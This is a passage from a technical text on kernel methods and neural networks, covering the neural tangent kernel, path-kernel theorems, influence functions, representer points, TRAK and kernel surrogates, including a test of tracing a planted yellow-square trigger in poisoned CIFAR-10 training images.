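Someone who already has a kernel machine may want weights on the original features, as in ordinary regression. In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) look for weights γ such that the linear model Xγ reproduces the kernel machine's training outputs, where each row of X is a training input. If the rows of X are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as training examples, some weights match the outputs exactly. Otherwise, they approximate the Gram matrix by one that a linear model can produce, and report the share of the Gram matrix's squared size that the approximation retains.

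The exact case is weaker than it sounds, because when the rows of X are linearly independent, a linear model can reproduce any list of training outputs, including those of a neural network. The match also need not hold at new inputs, as Groenen and Greenacre point out. Suppose a Gaussian kernel machine with length scale 1 has a single training example at x = 2 and outputs 0.9 there. A linear model with weight 0.45 reproduces this output exactly, but at x = 4 it outputs 1.8 and the kernel machine outputs 0.12.

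In their first application, they predicted the sugar content of apples from 255 spectral features, with 119 apples for training. The kernel machine and its linear version had the same training error, but the kernel machine usually did better on new apples. In the second, they predicted Crohn's disease from 48 groups of gut bacteria in 975 people. There were more people than features, and the linear approximation retained about 75 per cent of the Gram matrix. The kernel machine misclassified 16.3 per cent of new cases, its linear version 20.0 per cent and ordinary logistic regression 20.6 per cent. The linear version therefore lost most of the kernel machine's advantage over logistic regression, and its weights cannot explain what the kernel machine learned beyond a linear rule.

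### Background data and causes

Critics of feature attributions object that the values depend on the choice of background, as they do in the two-feature case. With both training inputs as the background, the interventional Shapley values were 0.329 and 1.023. With only (1, 2), they are 0.658 and 2.047, and with only (0, 0) both are zero, because the input is identical to the background. An applicant can therefore receive one explanation when compared with successful applicants and another when compared with everybody, even though the model and the prediction are the same. Setting the unknown similarities to 1 removes the background, but this is also a choice, and it is harder to describe.

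This dependence is harmless if the explanation states its background, since "why this output rather than the average for these people?" is a definite question. Choosing between the interventional and observational versions is harder. Chau and colleagues summarise a dispute in which Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on causal grounds, while Frye and colleagues object that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. In the two-feature case, the interventional version uses the model's outputs at (0, 2) and (1, 0), combinations that never occur in the data. Such combinations can distort the attributions because a Gaussian kernel machine's output far from the data is close to zero, regardless of the true value there.

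The observational version mostly avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can credit a feature the model doesn't use if that feature predicts one it does. Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the purpose, because the interventional version is true to the model and the observational version is true to the data. The interventional version is usually better for auditing what the model computes, along with a check of how many combined inputs lie far from the data.

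Neither version shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. A model that predicts Crohn's disease can give a bacterium a large attribution whether the bacterium contributes to the disease, the disease alters the bacterium, or diet affects both. The predictions could be the same in all three cases, but removing the bacterium would help the patient only in the first. Attributions can also differ between models of the same data. When Chau and colleagues modeled house prices, the feature that ranked as most important with a Gaussian kernel did not rank first with a Matérn kernel.

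## Is a trained neural network a kernel machine?

A kernel machine is easy to audit largely because it uses the same kernel for every query and training example. A neural network is not defined by such a kernel, but each step of gradient descent changes its output by a weighted sum of kernel values.

### The kernel in one gradient step

Let f be a network with parameters w, trained on the total loss Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), and let L′ᵢ be the derivative of the loss at example i with respect to the output there. Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every parameter. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η changes the parameters by −η Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). To first order, the output at any input x changes by the inner product of that step with ∇f(x):

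change in f(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ L′ᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, z) = ∇f(x)·∇f(z)

The function k is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), called the empirical NTK when computed on a finite network. It is the inner product of the feature vectors ∇f(x) and ∇f(z), so it is a kernel for any parameter values. Two inputs are similar under it if the parameter changes that raise the output at one also raise it at the other.

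If the output is linear in the parameters, f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, its gradient with respect to w is Φ(x) throughout training. Every step therefore uses the same kernel, so gradient descent produces a kernel sum. In a neural network, the gradient ∇f(x) depends on w, so the kernel can change from step to step. Whether the trained network is a kernel machine depends on how the kernel changes during training.

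### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of a fully connected network stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. They draw the initial parameters independently from a normal distribution and divide each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the number of units in the layer below. As the width grows, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function in the units and the variance of the initial parameters. The kernel then stays at that limit up to any fixed training time, provided that the nonlinear function has a bounded second derivative and the total error signal over training stays bounded, as it does for the squared error.

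The kernel stays constant because a wide network can fit the labels through tiny changes to many units. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, moving the parameters a fixed distance changes the gradient ∇f(x) by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√n, while the length of the gradient stays about the same as n grows.

With a constant kernel and squared error, training to convergence gives

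f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − y₀)

where f₀ is the network's function before training and y₀ lists its outputs at the training inputs. This is the starting function plus the least-norm exact fit to the remaining differences, the same form that kernel ridge regression approaches as λ goes to zero. The part of the error along each eigenvector of K shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so stopping early has a similar effect to the penalty λ.

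The network's starting output f₀ is random even though the limiting kernel is not. Two infinitely wide networks trained on the same data therefore make different predictions, unless their designer sets f₀ to zero.

### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the constant kernel is not specific to wide networks. They compared a model with its linearisation, which keeps only the first-order effect of moving the parameters from their starting values. Training is lazy if the model and its linearisation follow nearly the same path until training stops. The trained network is then close to its starting function plus a kernel sum that uses the starting kernel.

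Lazy training happens when a parameter change large enough to fit the labels is too small to alter the gradients much. For the squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

κ = (size of the initial error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the gradient)² ≪ 1

Multiplying a model's output by a large number α, while keeping its starting output near zero, reduces κ in proportion to 1/α. Almost any differentiable model can therefore train lazily, even a small one. Large width doesn't guarantee lazy training, because if a two-layer network with m hidden units divides its output by m instead of √m, its features still change during training even as m goes to infinity.

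Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when trained lazily. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain why neural networks succeed on difficult tasks.

### Cross-entropy loss

The kernel does not stay constant if a network is trained for long enough with the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The network outputs a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. No finite logits give the correct class a probability of 1, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits. The parameters then move ever further from their starting values, which changes the kernel.

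Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that wide networks still train lazily under either of two conditions:

- The loss includes a penalty (β/2)‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the list of starting parameters and β is positive.
- Every class has a positive target probability. With two classes and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, the best difference between the logits is ln 19 ≈ 2.94, which is finite.

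Under these conditions, the gap between the network and its linearisation shrinks roughly like 1/√n as the layer width n grows, and this holds throughout training. The result concerns the kernel of the logits, but the kernel of the probabilities can still change because softmax is nonlinear.

With the penalty, the trained logits approach the starting logits plus a kernel sum. For each class, an example's coefficient is its target probability minus its predicted probability, divided by β. These coefficients are the multi-class version of those in kernel logistic regression, with β in place of 2λ.

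Plenk and colleagues trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. With ordinary labels, the kernel kept growing during training. With the softened targets, it settled, but some way from its starting value. A penalty of β = 0.01 kept it almost constant, even in a fairly narrow network. Ordinary weight decay does not meet the first condition, because it pulls the parameters towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

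### A small network whose kernel changes

The network f(x) = v(u·x) has one hidden unit and no nonlinear function. Its parameters are the vector u = (u₁, u₂) and the number v. The derivative of the output with respect to u is vx, and the derivative with respect to v is u·x, so the neural tangent kernel is

k(x, z) = (u·x)(u·z) + v² x·z

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 1, so that the target function is x₁. The inputs are isotropic in the sense that x₁² and x₂² both average 1 over the two examples and x₁x₂ averages zero. Training starts from u = 0 and v = 0.1 and takes infinitely small steps on the squared error. The kernel is initially 0.01 x·z, which gives the two training inputs a similarity of zero.

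Gradient descent keeps u₂ at zero here, because the two examples always have equal errors and their effects on u₂ cancel. It also keeps v² − u₁² at its starting value of 0.01. The network fits the labels when vu₁ = 1, and the two equations give v² = 1.005 and u₁² = 0.995. The final kernel is therefore close to

2x₁z₁ + x₂z₂

The next table shows the kernel during training. The last column is the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the two training inputs.

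| Learned slope vu₁ | Coefficient of x₁z₁ | Coefficient of x₂z₂ | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.505 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.005 | 0.33 |

Training has made two inputs with the same label similar, although they were at right angles before. If the labels had depended on x₂ instead, the second coordinate would have gained the extra weight. Most of the change in the kernel's shape happens before the network has learned a tenth of the slope, and afterwards the kernel mainly grows in scale.

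Starting from v = 10 instead makes the same network lazy. The learned function is again x₁, but the kernel only moves from 100 x·z to about 100.02 x₁z₁ + 100.01 x₂z₂. The condition of Chizat and colleagues separates the two cases, since κ is 1/v² at the start, which is 100 for the small start and 0.01 for the large one. *Get rich quick* (2024) treats such cases as points on a spectrum. It solves this type of network exactly and traces the degree of laziness to conserved quantities such as v² − ‖u‖². *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) finds that the kernel also adapts to the labels in deep linear networks, and more strongly as the depth grows.

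### The path-kernel theorem

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) gives a formula that also holds when the kernel changes during training. It requires only that the output and the loss are differentiable and that the gradient descent steps are very small.

1. As the step size goes to zero, the parameters follow a smooth path w(t), on which dw/dt is minus the gradient of the total loss.
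2. By the chain rule, the output at a fixed query x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt.
3. The gradient of the total loss is Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). Substituting it gives df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ(t) k_t(x, xᵢ), where k_t is the neural tangent kernel at time t.
4. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) k_t(x, xᵢ) dt

5. Define the path kernel P(x, z) = ∫ k_t(x, z) dt, which is a kernel because it is a limit of sums of kernels. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, xᵢ) gives

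f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ = −∫ L′ᵢ(t) k_t(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ)

The formula in step 4 gives each training example's exact contribution to the prediction, which is its error signal times its similarity to the query, summed over training. The formula also extends to training on random batches, where an example contributes nothing in the steps that leave it out. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that a changing learning rate only adds a factor inside the integral.

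### The coefficients depend on the query

The formula in step 5 looks like a kernel machine, but both aᵢ and f₀ depend on x. Domingos concedes this in a remark after the proof but argues that the aᵢ still play a role similar to ordinary example weights. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (Incudini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) writes the coefficients and the constant explicitly as functions of x.

To see how much this matters, suppose training has two periods of equal length, and −L′ᵢ for one example is 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The table lists three queries whose tangent-kernel similarity to the example changes between the periods.

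| Query | Similarity in period 1 | Similarity in period 2 | Path kernel | Contribution | aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | undefined |

The example is equally similar to queries A and B under the path kernel, but it contributes twice as much to A as to B. Its path-kernel similarity to query C is zero, so no coefficient can reproduce its contribution to C.

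If the coefficients may depend on the query, any function can be written as such a sum, so the form also doesn't distinguish the model from other functions. With a Gaussian kernel k and a single training input x₁, any function g equals a₁(x)k(x, x₁) when a₁(x) = g(x)/k(x, x₁). The theorem is informative only about how training produces the terms, which step 4 already gives. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) calls the dependence on x "difficult to interpret" and notes that only the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine.

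Domingos also offers a version in which every coefficient is −1 and the kernel includes the error signal, giving ∫ L′ᵢ(t) k_t(x, xᵢ) dt. But L′ᵢ depends on the training example xᵢ and not on the query x, so swapping the two inputs changes the result. Because the function is not symmetric, the theory of kernels does not apply to it.

If the kernel changes only in scale, so that k_t(x, z) = s(t)·k(x, z) for a fixed kernel k, the coefficients no longer depend on x. Example i in step 4 then contributes k(x, xᵢ) times the constant −∫ L′ᵢ(t)s(t) dt. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that training can come close to this case. When the initial weights are small and the inputs are isotropic, the kernel changes shape while the output is still tiny and then grows only in scale, as in the table for the small network. The trained network is then close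 to a true kernel machine that uses the network's final kernel. Their derivation covers linear networks, and they report the same pattern in experiments with nonlinear ones. If the data has much more variance in some directions than in others, the kernel keeps changing shape while the loss falls, and the trained network differs from that kernel machine.

### The exact path kernel

Real training takes steps of finite size, so Domingos's formula holds only approximately for it. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed this approximation. During step s, the parameters move in a straight line from w_s to w_{s+1}. The change in the output at x is exactly the average of ∇f(x) along that line, multiplied by the movement of the parameters. The movement is −η Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), with the training gradients taken at w_s, the start of the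 step. Therefore

change in f(x) = −η Σᵢ L′ᵢ (average of ∇f(x) along the step)·(∇f(xᵢ) at its start)

The expression treats the query and the training example differently. To restore symmetry, Bell and colleagues give every input a hidden tag marking it as a training or query copy. A training copy uses its gradient at the start of the step, and a query copy uses its gradient as it varies along the step. The result is a kernel on tagged inputs, called the exact path kernel. Its coefficients −ηL′ᵢ do not depend on x.

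The coefficients depend on the training step, so the trained network is a constant plus an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each step. A run of 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples gives ten million terms, and evaluating them requires the parameters from every step. For a network with 100 million parameters trained for 100,000 steps, storing all of those parameters at four bytes each would take 40 terabytes. Bell and colleagues used such an ensemble to match the outputs of small classifiers very closely.

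The ensemble becomes a single kernel machine if the loss derivative L′ᵢ stays constant throughout training, because we can then add the kernels from all the steps. Bell and colleagues show that L′ᵢ is constant for cross-entropy if the network's outputs are the logarithms of the class probabilities. The loss is then the negative of the correct class's output, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. If we treat the logits as the outputs instead, the derivative for the correct class is its predicted probability minus 1. With three classes, it might go from −0.67 at the start of training to −0.01 at the end. The same training run therefore gives one kernel machine or thousands, depending on which outputs we choose.

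Although the derivative is constant, an example's influence can still change during training. As the model becomes confident about an example, the gradient of its log-probability shrinks, and this gradient is now part of the kernel. Every example has the same coefficient, the step size, so the coefficients don't distinguish one example from another. The kernel has an entry for every pair of classes, and an example's label determines which entry it uses.

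The tags make the single kernel machine less remarkable than it sounds. Once training copies can have their own features, we could multiply those features by the changing error signal for any loss, including the squared error, and again give every example the same coefficient. The kernel would be valid on tagged inputs, but it would contain everything the fitting procedure did.

The network's output before training must also be the same for all inputs. Otherwise the constant in the formula is f₀(x), which can contain information about the query that no training example accounts for. Bell and colleagues meet this condition by setting the final layer's weights to zero, which gives all classes equal probability at the start. A fine-tuned model does not start with a constant output, so the formula explains the effect of fine-tuning but not the original network.

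The kernel is also not unique. Bell and colleagues note that changing the parameters one at a time within a step, instead of moving them all together in a straight line, gives another kernel machine with the same outputs. For steps of finite size, the two machines can divide a prediction differently among the training examples.

### Which guarantees carry over?

A kernel known only after training gives an exact formula for the trained network, but many proofs about kernel machines assume a kernel chosen before the labels are seen. The table compares a lazily trained network with one whose kernel changed during training.

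| Property of kernel machines | Lazy network | Network with a changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up to the prediction | Approximately, plus the starting function | Exactly, over the whole training path |
| One coefficient per example for all queries | Approximately | Only in special cases |
| The data determine the function | Approximately, given the starting function | Not in general |
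| A formula gives removal effects | Approximately | No |
| The norm limits changes between inputs | Approximately | Yes, with distances computed from the network |
| The norm bounds the average error on new inputs | Approximately | Needs a separate proof |

The small network shows why the deletion formula fails. With the small initialization, the final kernel is about 2x₁z₁ + x₂z₂. Fitting both examples exactly with this kernel gives x₁, the function the network learned. If we delete the example at (1, −1) and keep the kernel, the fit becomes (2x₁ + x₂)/3, and the prediction at (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.67. Retraining without that example gives approximately (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the prediction falls to 0.50. The formula misses a third of the effect of removing the example because that example had helped to shape the kernel.

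The limit on how much a function can differ between inputs still applies to the change made by training, because it holds for any function in an RKHS, regardless of how the kernel was found. For infinitely small steps, the path-kernel features of x are the gradients of the network's output at x with respect to its parameters, taken at all times during training. The change f(x) − f₀(x) is the inner product of those features with the velocity of the parameters, so it belongs to the path kernel's RKHS. Its squared norm is at most the integral of ‖dw/dt‖², which equals the total fall in the training loss. If the loss falls by 4, the change made by training can differ between two inputs by at most twice their path-kernel distance. This distance measures how much the network's gradients at the two inputs differ along the whole path. The corresponding distance for a Gaussian kernel is at most r/ℓ,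 but an auditor would have to bound the distance for a network separately.

The bound on average error does not carry over directly, because it requires a fixed kernel and a limit B on the norm. Suppose the small network has 100 uncorrelated input coordinates with variance 1, and the target is x₁. The complexity term depends on the squared norm of the learned function times the average of k(x, x), which is 100 with the starting kernel and about 50.5 with the final one. Training would reduce this product by the same amount if the target were any other coordinate. The final kernel therefore makes whatever function the network has learned look simpler, so a valid proof has to allow for all the kernels that other labels could have produced. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives such a proof, using a kernel that depends on the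 training path.

Uncertainty estimates also need to be rechecked. Bell and colleagues used their kernel for Gaussian process regression on a small classification problem and found that the standard deviation fell with distance from the training data in most directions, whereas it rises with a Gaussian kernel.

For a lazy network, the architecture and random initialisation determine the kernel. The earlier proofs therefore apply to the network's linearisation, which approximates the network more closely as its width grows. But the experiments of Chizat and colleagues suggest that networks that work well in practice are often far from lazy, so the strongest guarantees are for networks quite unlike them.

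### Does the theorem cast doubt on representation learning?

Domingos argues that his theorem casts doubt on the widely held view that deep networks succeed through representation learning, in which training discovers useful features of the data. He writes that a deep network relies on predefined features, which are the gradients of a function chosen in advance, and that gradient descent only selects among them. He adds that the network's weights are a superposition of the training examples and are therefore easier to interpret.

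The superposition claim is correct in that the total change in the parameters is a sum of training gradients, weighted by the error signals along the training path. But each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, and a person can't tell what any of these vectors represents just from knowing that the weights are a sum of them.

The argument against representation learning is much weaker. The formula for the gradient is fixed in advance, but the gradient's value at an input depends on the parameters, and the labels determine which parameter values the network takes during training. In the small network, this is how (1, 1) and (1, −1) went from unrelated to similar. That process is representation learning, even if it is called "selection".

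The theorem also applies to both initializations of the small network. With v = 10 the kernel barely changes, and with v = 0.1 it adapts to the labels. The theorem therefore cannot show which of these happens in a real network. That evidence has to come from measuring kernels during training and from comparing networks to fixed-kernel methods on the same tasks. Some tasks require far more examples with a fixed kernel than with a network.

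Domingos also suggests that deep networks can fail after small changes to an input partly because they are kernel machines. The attack experiments of Yadav and colleagues make this doubtful, because their kernel machines often withstood such changes much better than networks with standard training.

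## How closely do kernel surrogates match trained neural networks?

An exact account of how training examples shaped a network requires the parameters from every training step, and developers rarely keep them all. Researchers therefore usually compute a kernel from the finished network and test how well a kernel machine with that kernel describes the network. Some tests compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's, while others retrain the network without certain examples. A surrogate can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, as the final kernel of the small linear network did.

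### Influence functions

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, into deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates an example's removal effect without retraining:

removal effect at x ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training objective. At a minimum of that objective, the gradients of all its terms sum to zero. Lowering the weight of example i by a small amount ε makes the sum nonzero, and the parameters have to move by about εH⁻¹∇Lᵢ to bring it back to zero. The estimate assumes that this linear relationship holds up to ε = 1, when the example is fully removed.

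This assumption can fail even for a kernel machine. In kernel ridge regression, the estimate is minus the example's label weight at x times its training error, whereas the exact formula uses the leave-one-out residual instead of the training error. For the prediction at x = 2 in the three-input example with λ = 0.1, the two compare as follows:

| Deleted input | Influence estimate | Exact removal effect |
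|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.005 | −0.039 |
| 1 | −0.128 | −0.962 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.600 |

The estimates have the right signs and ranking but are only about a tenth of the true size. The function fits each label so closely that the training errors are tiny and don't show how badly the other examples predict that label. A network that fits almost all its training labels may have the same problem.

Influence functions are harder to apply to neural networks, because training may stop before it reaches a minimum, the Hessian H may have no inverse, and retraining can end in a different solution. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested networks on data sets from Iris, with 150 flowers, to ImageNet, and found that the accuracy of influence estimates depended strongly on the network's depth, width and regularisation. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran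 and colleagues, 2023) re-examined those experiments, including how the estimates were validated. Retraining a network is also an unreliable way to check the estimates, because a different random seed can change a prediction more than deleting one example does.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) partly defends influence functions. It found that their estimates often miss the effect of retraining without a given example but closely track the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly the effect of raising the loss on that example while keeping the network close to its current parameters and outputs. This quantity can still help to find mislabelled examples, but it does not measure what the network would have done if it had never seen the example.

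### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoided second derivatives by looking only at the last layer. This layer usually multiplies a vector of learned features h(x) by a matrix of weights, so the logits are linear in h(x). Suppose training penalises the squared size of these weights and has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Then each logit is exactly

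f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ h(xᵢ)·h(x), with aᵢ = −L′ᵢ/(2λn)

This is the earlier coefficient formula for regularised kernel methods, with an extra n because Yeh and colleagues average the losses. They call each term a representer value. The earlier layers can have any architecture because the theorem takes their features as given.

Many networks do not meet these conditions, so Yeh and colleagues also refit the last layer with the penalty to reproduce an existing network's outputs. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the refitted outputs had a Pearson correlation of almost 1 with the originals. This is weaker evidence of a close match than it may seem, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. For example, if a network gives four inputs probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, and a surrogate gives them 0.02, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, the Pearson correlation is 0.9998, although the surrogate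 reverses the order within both the low pair and the high pair.

The method did help diagnose a network's errors on images of antelopes. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those with the most negative representer values. These four images showed antelopes with larger animals and had labels such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues suggested removing such images or allowing more than one label per image, but did not report retraining the network to confirm that these images caused the errors.

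In another test, they flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem and inspected the examples with the largest coefficients first. This method found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and correcting them led to higher test accuracy. But the size of a coefficient is proportional to the slope of the loss, so the test amounts to checking the examples the model fits worst. It provides little evidence about whether the similarities h(xᵢ)·h(x) explain individual predictions.

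The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points depend only on the final layer's features, while influence functions use the entire model. A training example from which the network learned a feature can therefore have a small representer value at every input where that feature matters.

### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradients of all the parameters. It treats the trained network as a kernel machine whose kernel is the network's empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of parameter gradients, and then applies a known deletion formula. For a classifier, the method has four steps.

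1. Take as the output the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of that class. Replace the network by its linearisation around the trained parameters, so that the gradient of this output becomes the feature vector of each example.
2. Multiply the gradients by a random matrix to shorten them. This approximately preserves their inner products. Write φᵢ for the shortened gradient of example i and Φ for the table of all of them.
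3. The problem is now a logistic regression, and one step of Newton's method approximates the effect of deleting an example.
4. Repeat this for a handful of networks trained separately, and average.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the simplified formula that results for a single network. The score of example i for a query x is

φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

The first part is a kernel, and the coefficient 1 − pᵢ does not depend on the query, so the score is a generalised representer as Tsai and colleagues define it. The full Newton formula also divides by a term that corrects for how closely the model follows each label, similar to the correction that influence functions lack. Park and colleagues found that the scores were no less predictive without this term.

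The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the outputs of networks retrained on many random subsets of the data. The method's prediction for each network is the sum of the scores it gives the examples in that subset, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. On CIFAR-10 and on a language task, TRAK matched a method that trains thousands of networks, using between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time. Influence functions did much worse, and similarity between internal representations had almost no predictive value.

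This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, because the predictions concern networks that were not used to compute the TRAK scores. But a rank correlation stays the same if all the scores are ten times too small, so a high correlation does not show that the predicted removal effects are the right size. The score also adds up the effects of single examples, and this sum can be badly wrong when a group contains near-duplicates.

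### A surrogate with the trace kernel

TRAK scores training examples but does not produce a separate model whose outputs can be compared with the network's. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, built one. A network with C classes has a gradient ∇f_c(x) for each class c, so the full NTK has C² values for every pair of inputs. They reduced these to one by adding up the inner products for matching classes and dividing by the lengths:

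k(x, z) = Σ_c ∇f_c(x)·∇f_c(z) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(z)‖)

where ‖∇f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the class gradients at x. They call this the trace NTK. Every input has a similarity of 1 to itself.

The surrogate is a kernel machine with one set of coefficients and one constant per class. Engel and colleagues fitted it to the training labels rather than the network's outputs, so its only information about the network comes through the kernel. They explain a prediction by listing each training example's contribution, including an equal share of the constant.

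Engel and colleagues compared each kernel surrogate with its trained network by the probability that each gives to the correct class, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of test inputs that the two models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and data set, including small image classifiers, three larger ones on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT on a test of grammatical acceptability. The surrogates' test accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the networks'. Engel and colleagues call this high faithfulness, but without ties, a correlation of 0.70 means that the models put 15 per cent of pairs in opposite orders, and 0.88 means 6 per cent.

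### Equal accuracy, different functions

Earlier studies often judged a surrogate by whether its test accuracy matched the network's. Two classifiers that are both 93 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 14 per cent of inputs, if they make their errors on different ones. They can also give very different probabilities where they agree on the class. Engel and colleagues fitted surrogates with six kernels to the same networks, with these results:

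| Kernel | ResNet-18: accuracy gap | ResNet-18: rank correlation | BERT: accuracy gap | BERT: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | −0.30 | 0.78 | +0.1 | 0.81 |
| Trace NTK, not divided by length | −0.52 | 0.66 | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trace NTK, shortened gradients | −0.20 | 0.74 | +0.1 | 0.80 |
| Gradient of the summed outputs, shortened | −0.30 | 0.41 | +0.5 | 0.72 |
| Features from several layers | −0.32 | 0.77 | −0.3 | 0.65 |
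| Last-layer features | −0.20 | 0.63 | −0.1 | 0.52 |

All the surrogates came within 0.6 points of the network's accuracy, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, the last-layer kernel had one of the smallest accuracy gaps and one of the lowest correlations.

The last-layer kernel can in principle reproduce the network's output, because that output is linear in the last-layer features. The refitting by Yeh and colleagues nearly did so. Fitting the same kernel to the labels instead can produce a different function, so the last-layer figures do not mean that the kernel lacks the necessary information.

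Even if a surrogate matched the network's outputs perfectly, the contributions it assigns to training examples could be wrong. With the kernel (x·z)², different sets of coefficients gave the same function but assigned importance to different red points. A surrogate's coefficients also come from a new fit, whereas the network's parameters come from training, during which the kernel may have changed. The surrogate shows how a kernel machine could produce these outputs from the training data. Testing whether the network depends on the same examples requires removing them and retraining it.

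### Poisoned training data

Engel and colleagues also tested whether the kernels can trace a planted fault. They poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images by adding a yellow square and giving them all the same label, so the trained network assigned this label to almost any image with a square. For each test image, they found the five training images with the highest kernel values and flagged the test image if at least three of the five were poisoned. With the trace NTK, 99.99 per cent of flagged images were poisoned, and the rule flagged every poisoned test image.

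The surrogate with the same kernel matched the network less well than before, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on clean test images and 0.57 on poisoned ones. Without division by length, the kernel still flagged images almost perfectly, but the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.13. Flagging uses the kernel without the surrogate's coefficients, and requires only that images with a yellow square resemble one another. Accurate flagging is therefore good evidence that the kernel is sensitive to what triggers the fault, but poor evidence that the surrogate's contributions explain the network's outputs. Because agreement was lower on poisoned images, an auditor should measure it on the kind of input under investigation and not only on ordinary test data.

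The last-layer kernel failed at flagging poisoned images. Engel and colleagues report that 1.65 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned and that it found 50.61 per cent of the poisoned images. These two figures may have been swapped. The test set had equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, so if the kernel had found half of the poisoned ones, at least a third of its flags would have been correct. On poisoned images, the last-layer surrogate's accuracy was 81 percentage points below the network's.

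### Why a list of five examples can mislead

In every case Engel and colleagues examined, many training images contributed to the output, and no small group dominated. A short list of the top images therefore leaves most of the output unexplained, and they conclude that showing such a list without the whole distribution is potentially misleading.

The spread depends partly on the kernel, and has been attributed to the division by length, which stops examples with large gradients from dominating. An auditor could therefore see a different spread with another kernel of similar accuracy. A summary by group, such as the total contribution of each class or data source, would be more informative here than a few images because it covers the whole sum.

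### High fidelity can miss what makes a network accurate

A surrogate's agreement with the network, often called fidelity, does not measure its agreement with the truth. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to the outputs of neural networks and measured fidelity with R², the share of the variance in those outputs that the surrogate reproduces. On data about medical insurance costs, fidelity was 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

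The surrogate missed 8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. The network's advantage over the ordinary linear model was 9 per cent of the variance in costs, so the part the surrogate missed could account for most of that advantage.

However, the surrogate's score of 0.67 is surprisingly low. If the two linear models were least-squares fits scored on their training data, the 0.11 gap between them would mean that adding a linear correction to the network's outputs could raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. This relation is only approximate on new data, but the surrogate's score still needs an independent check. The general argument does not depend on that score.

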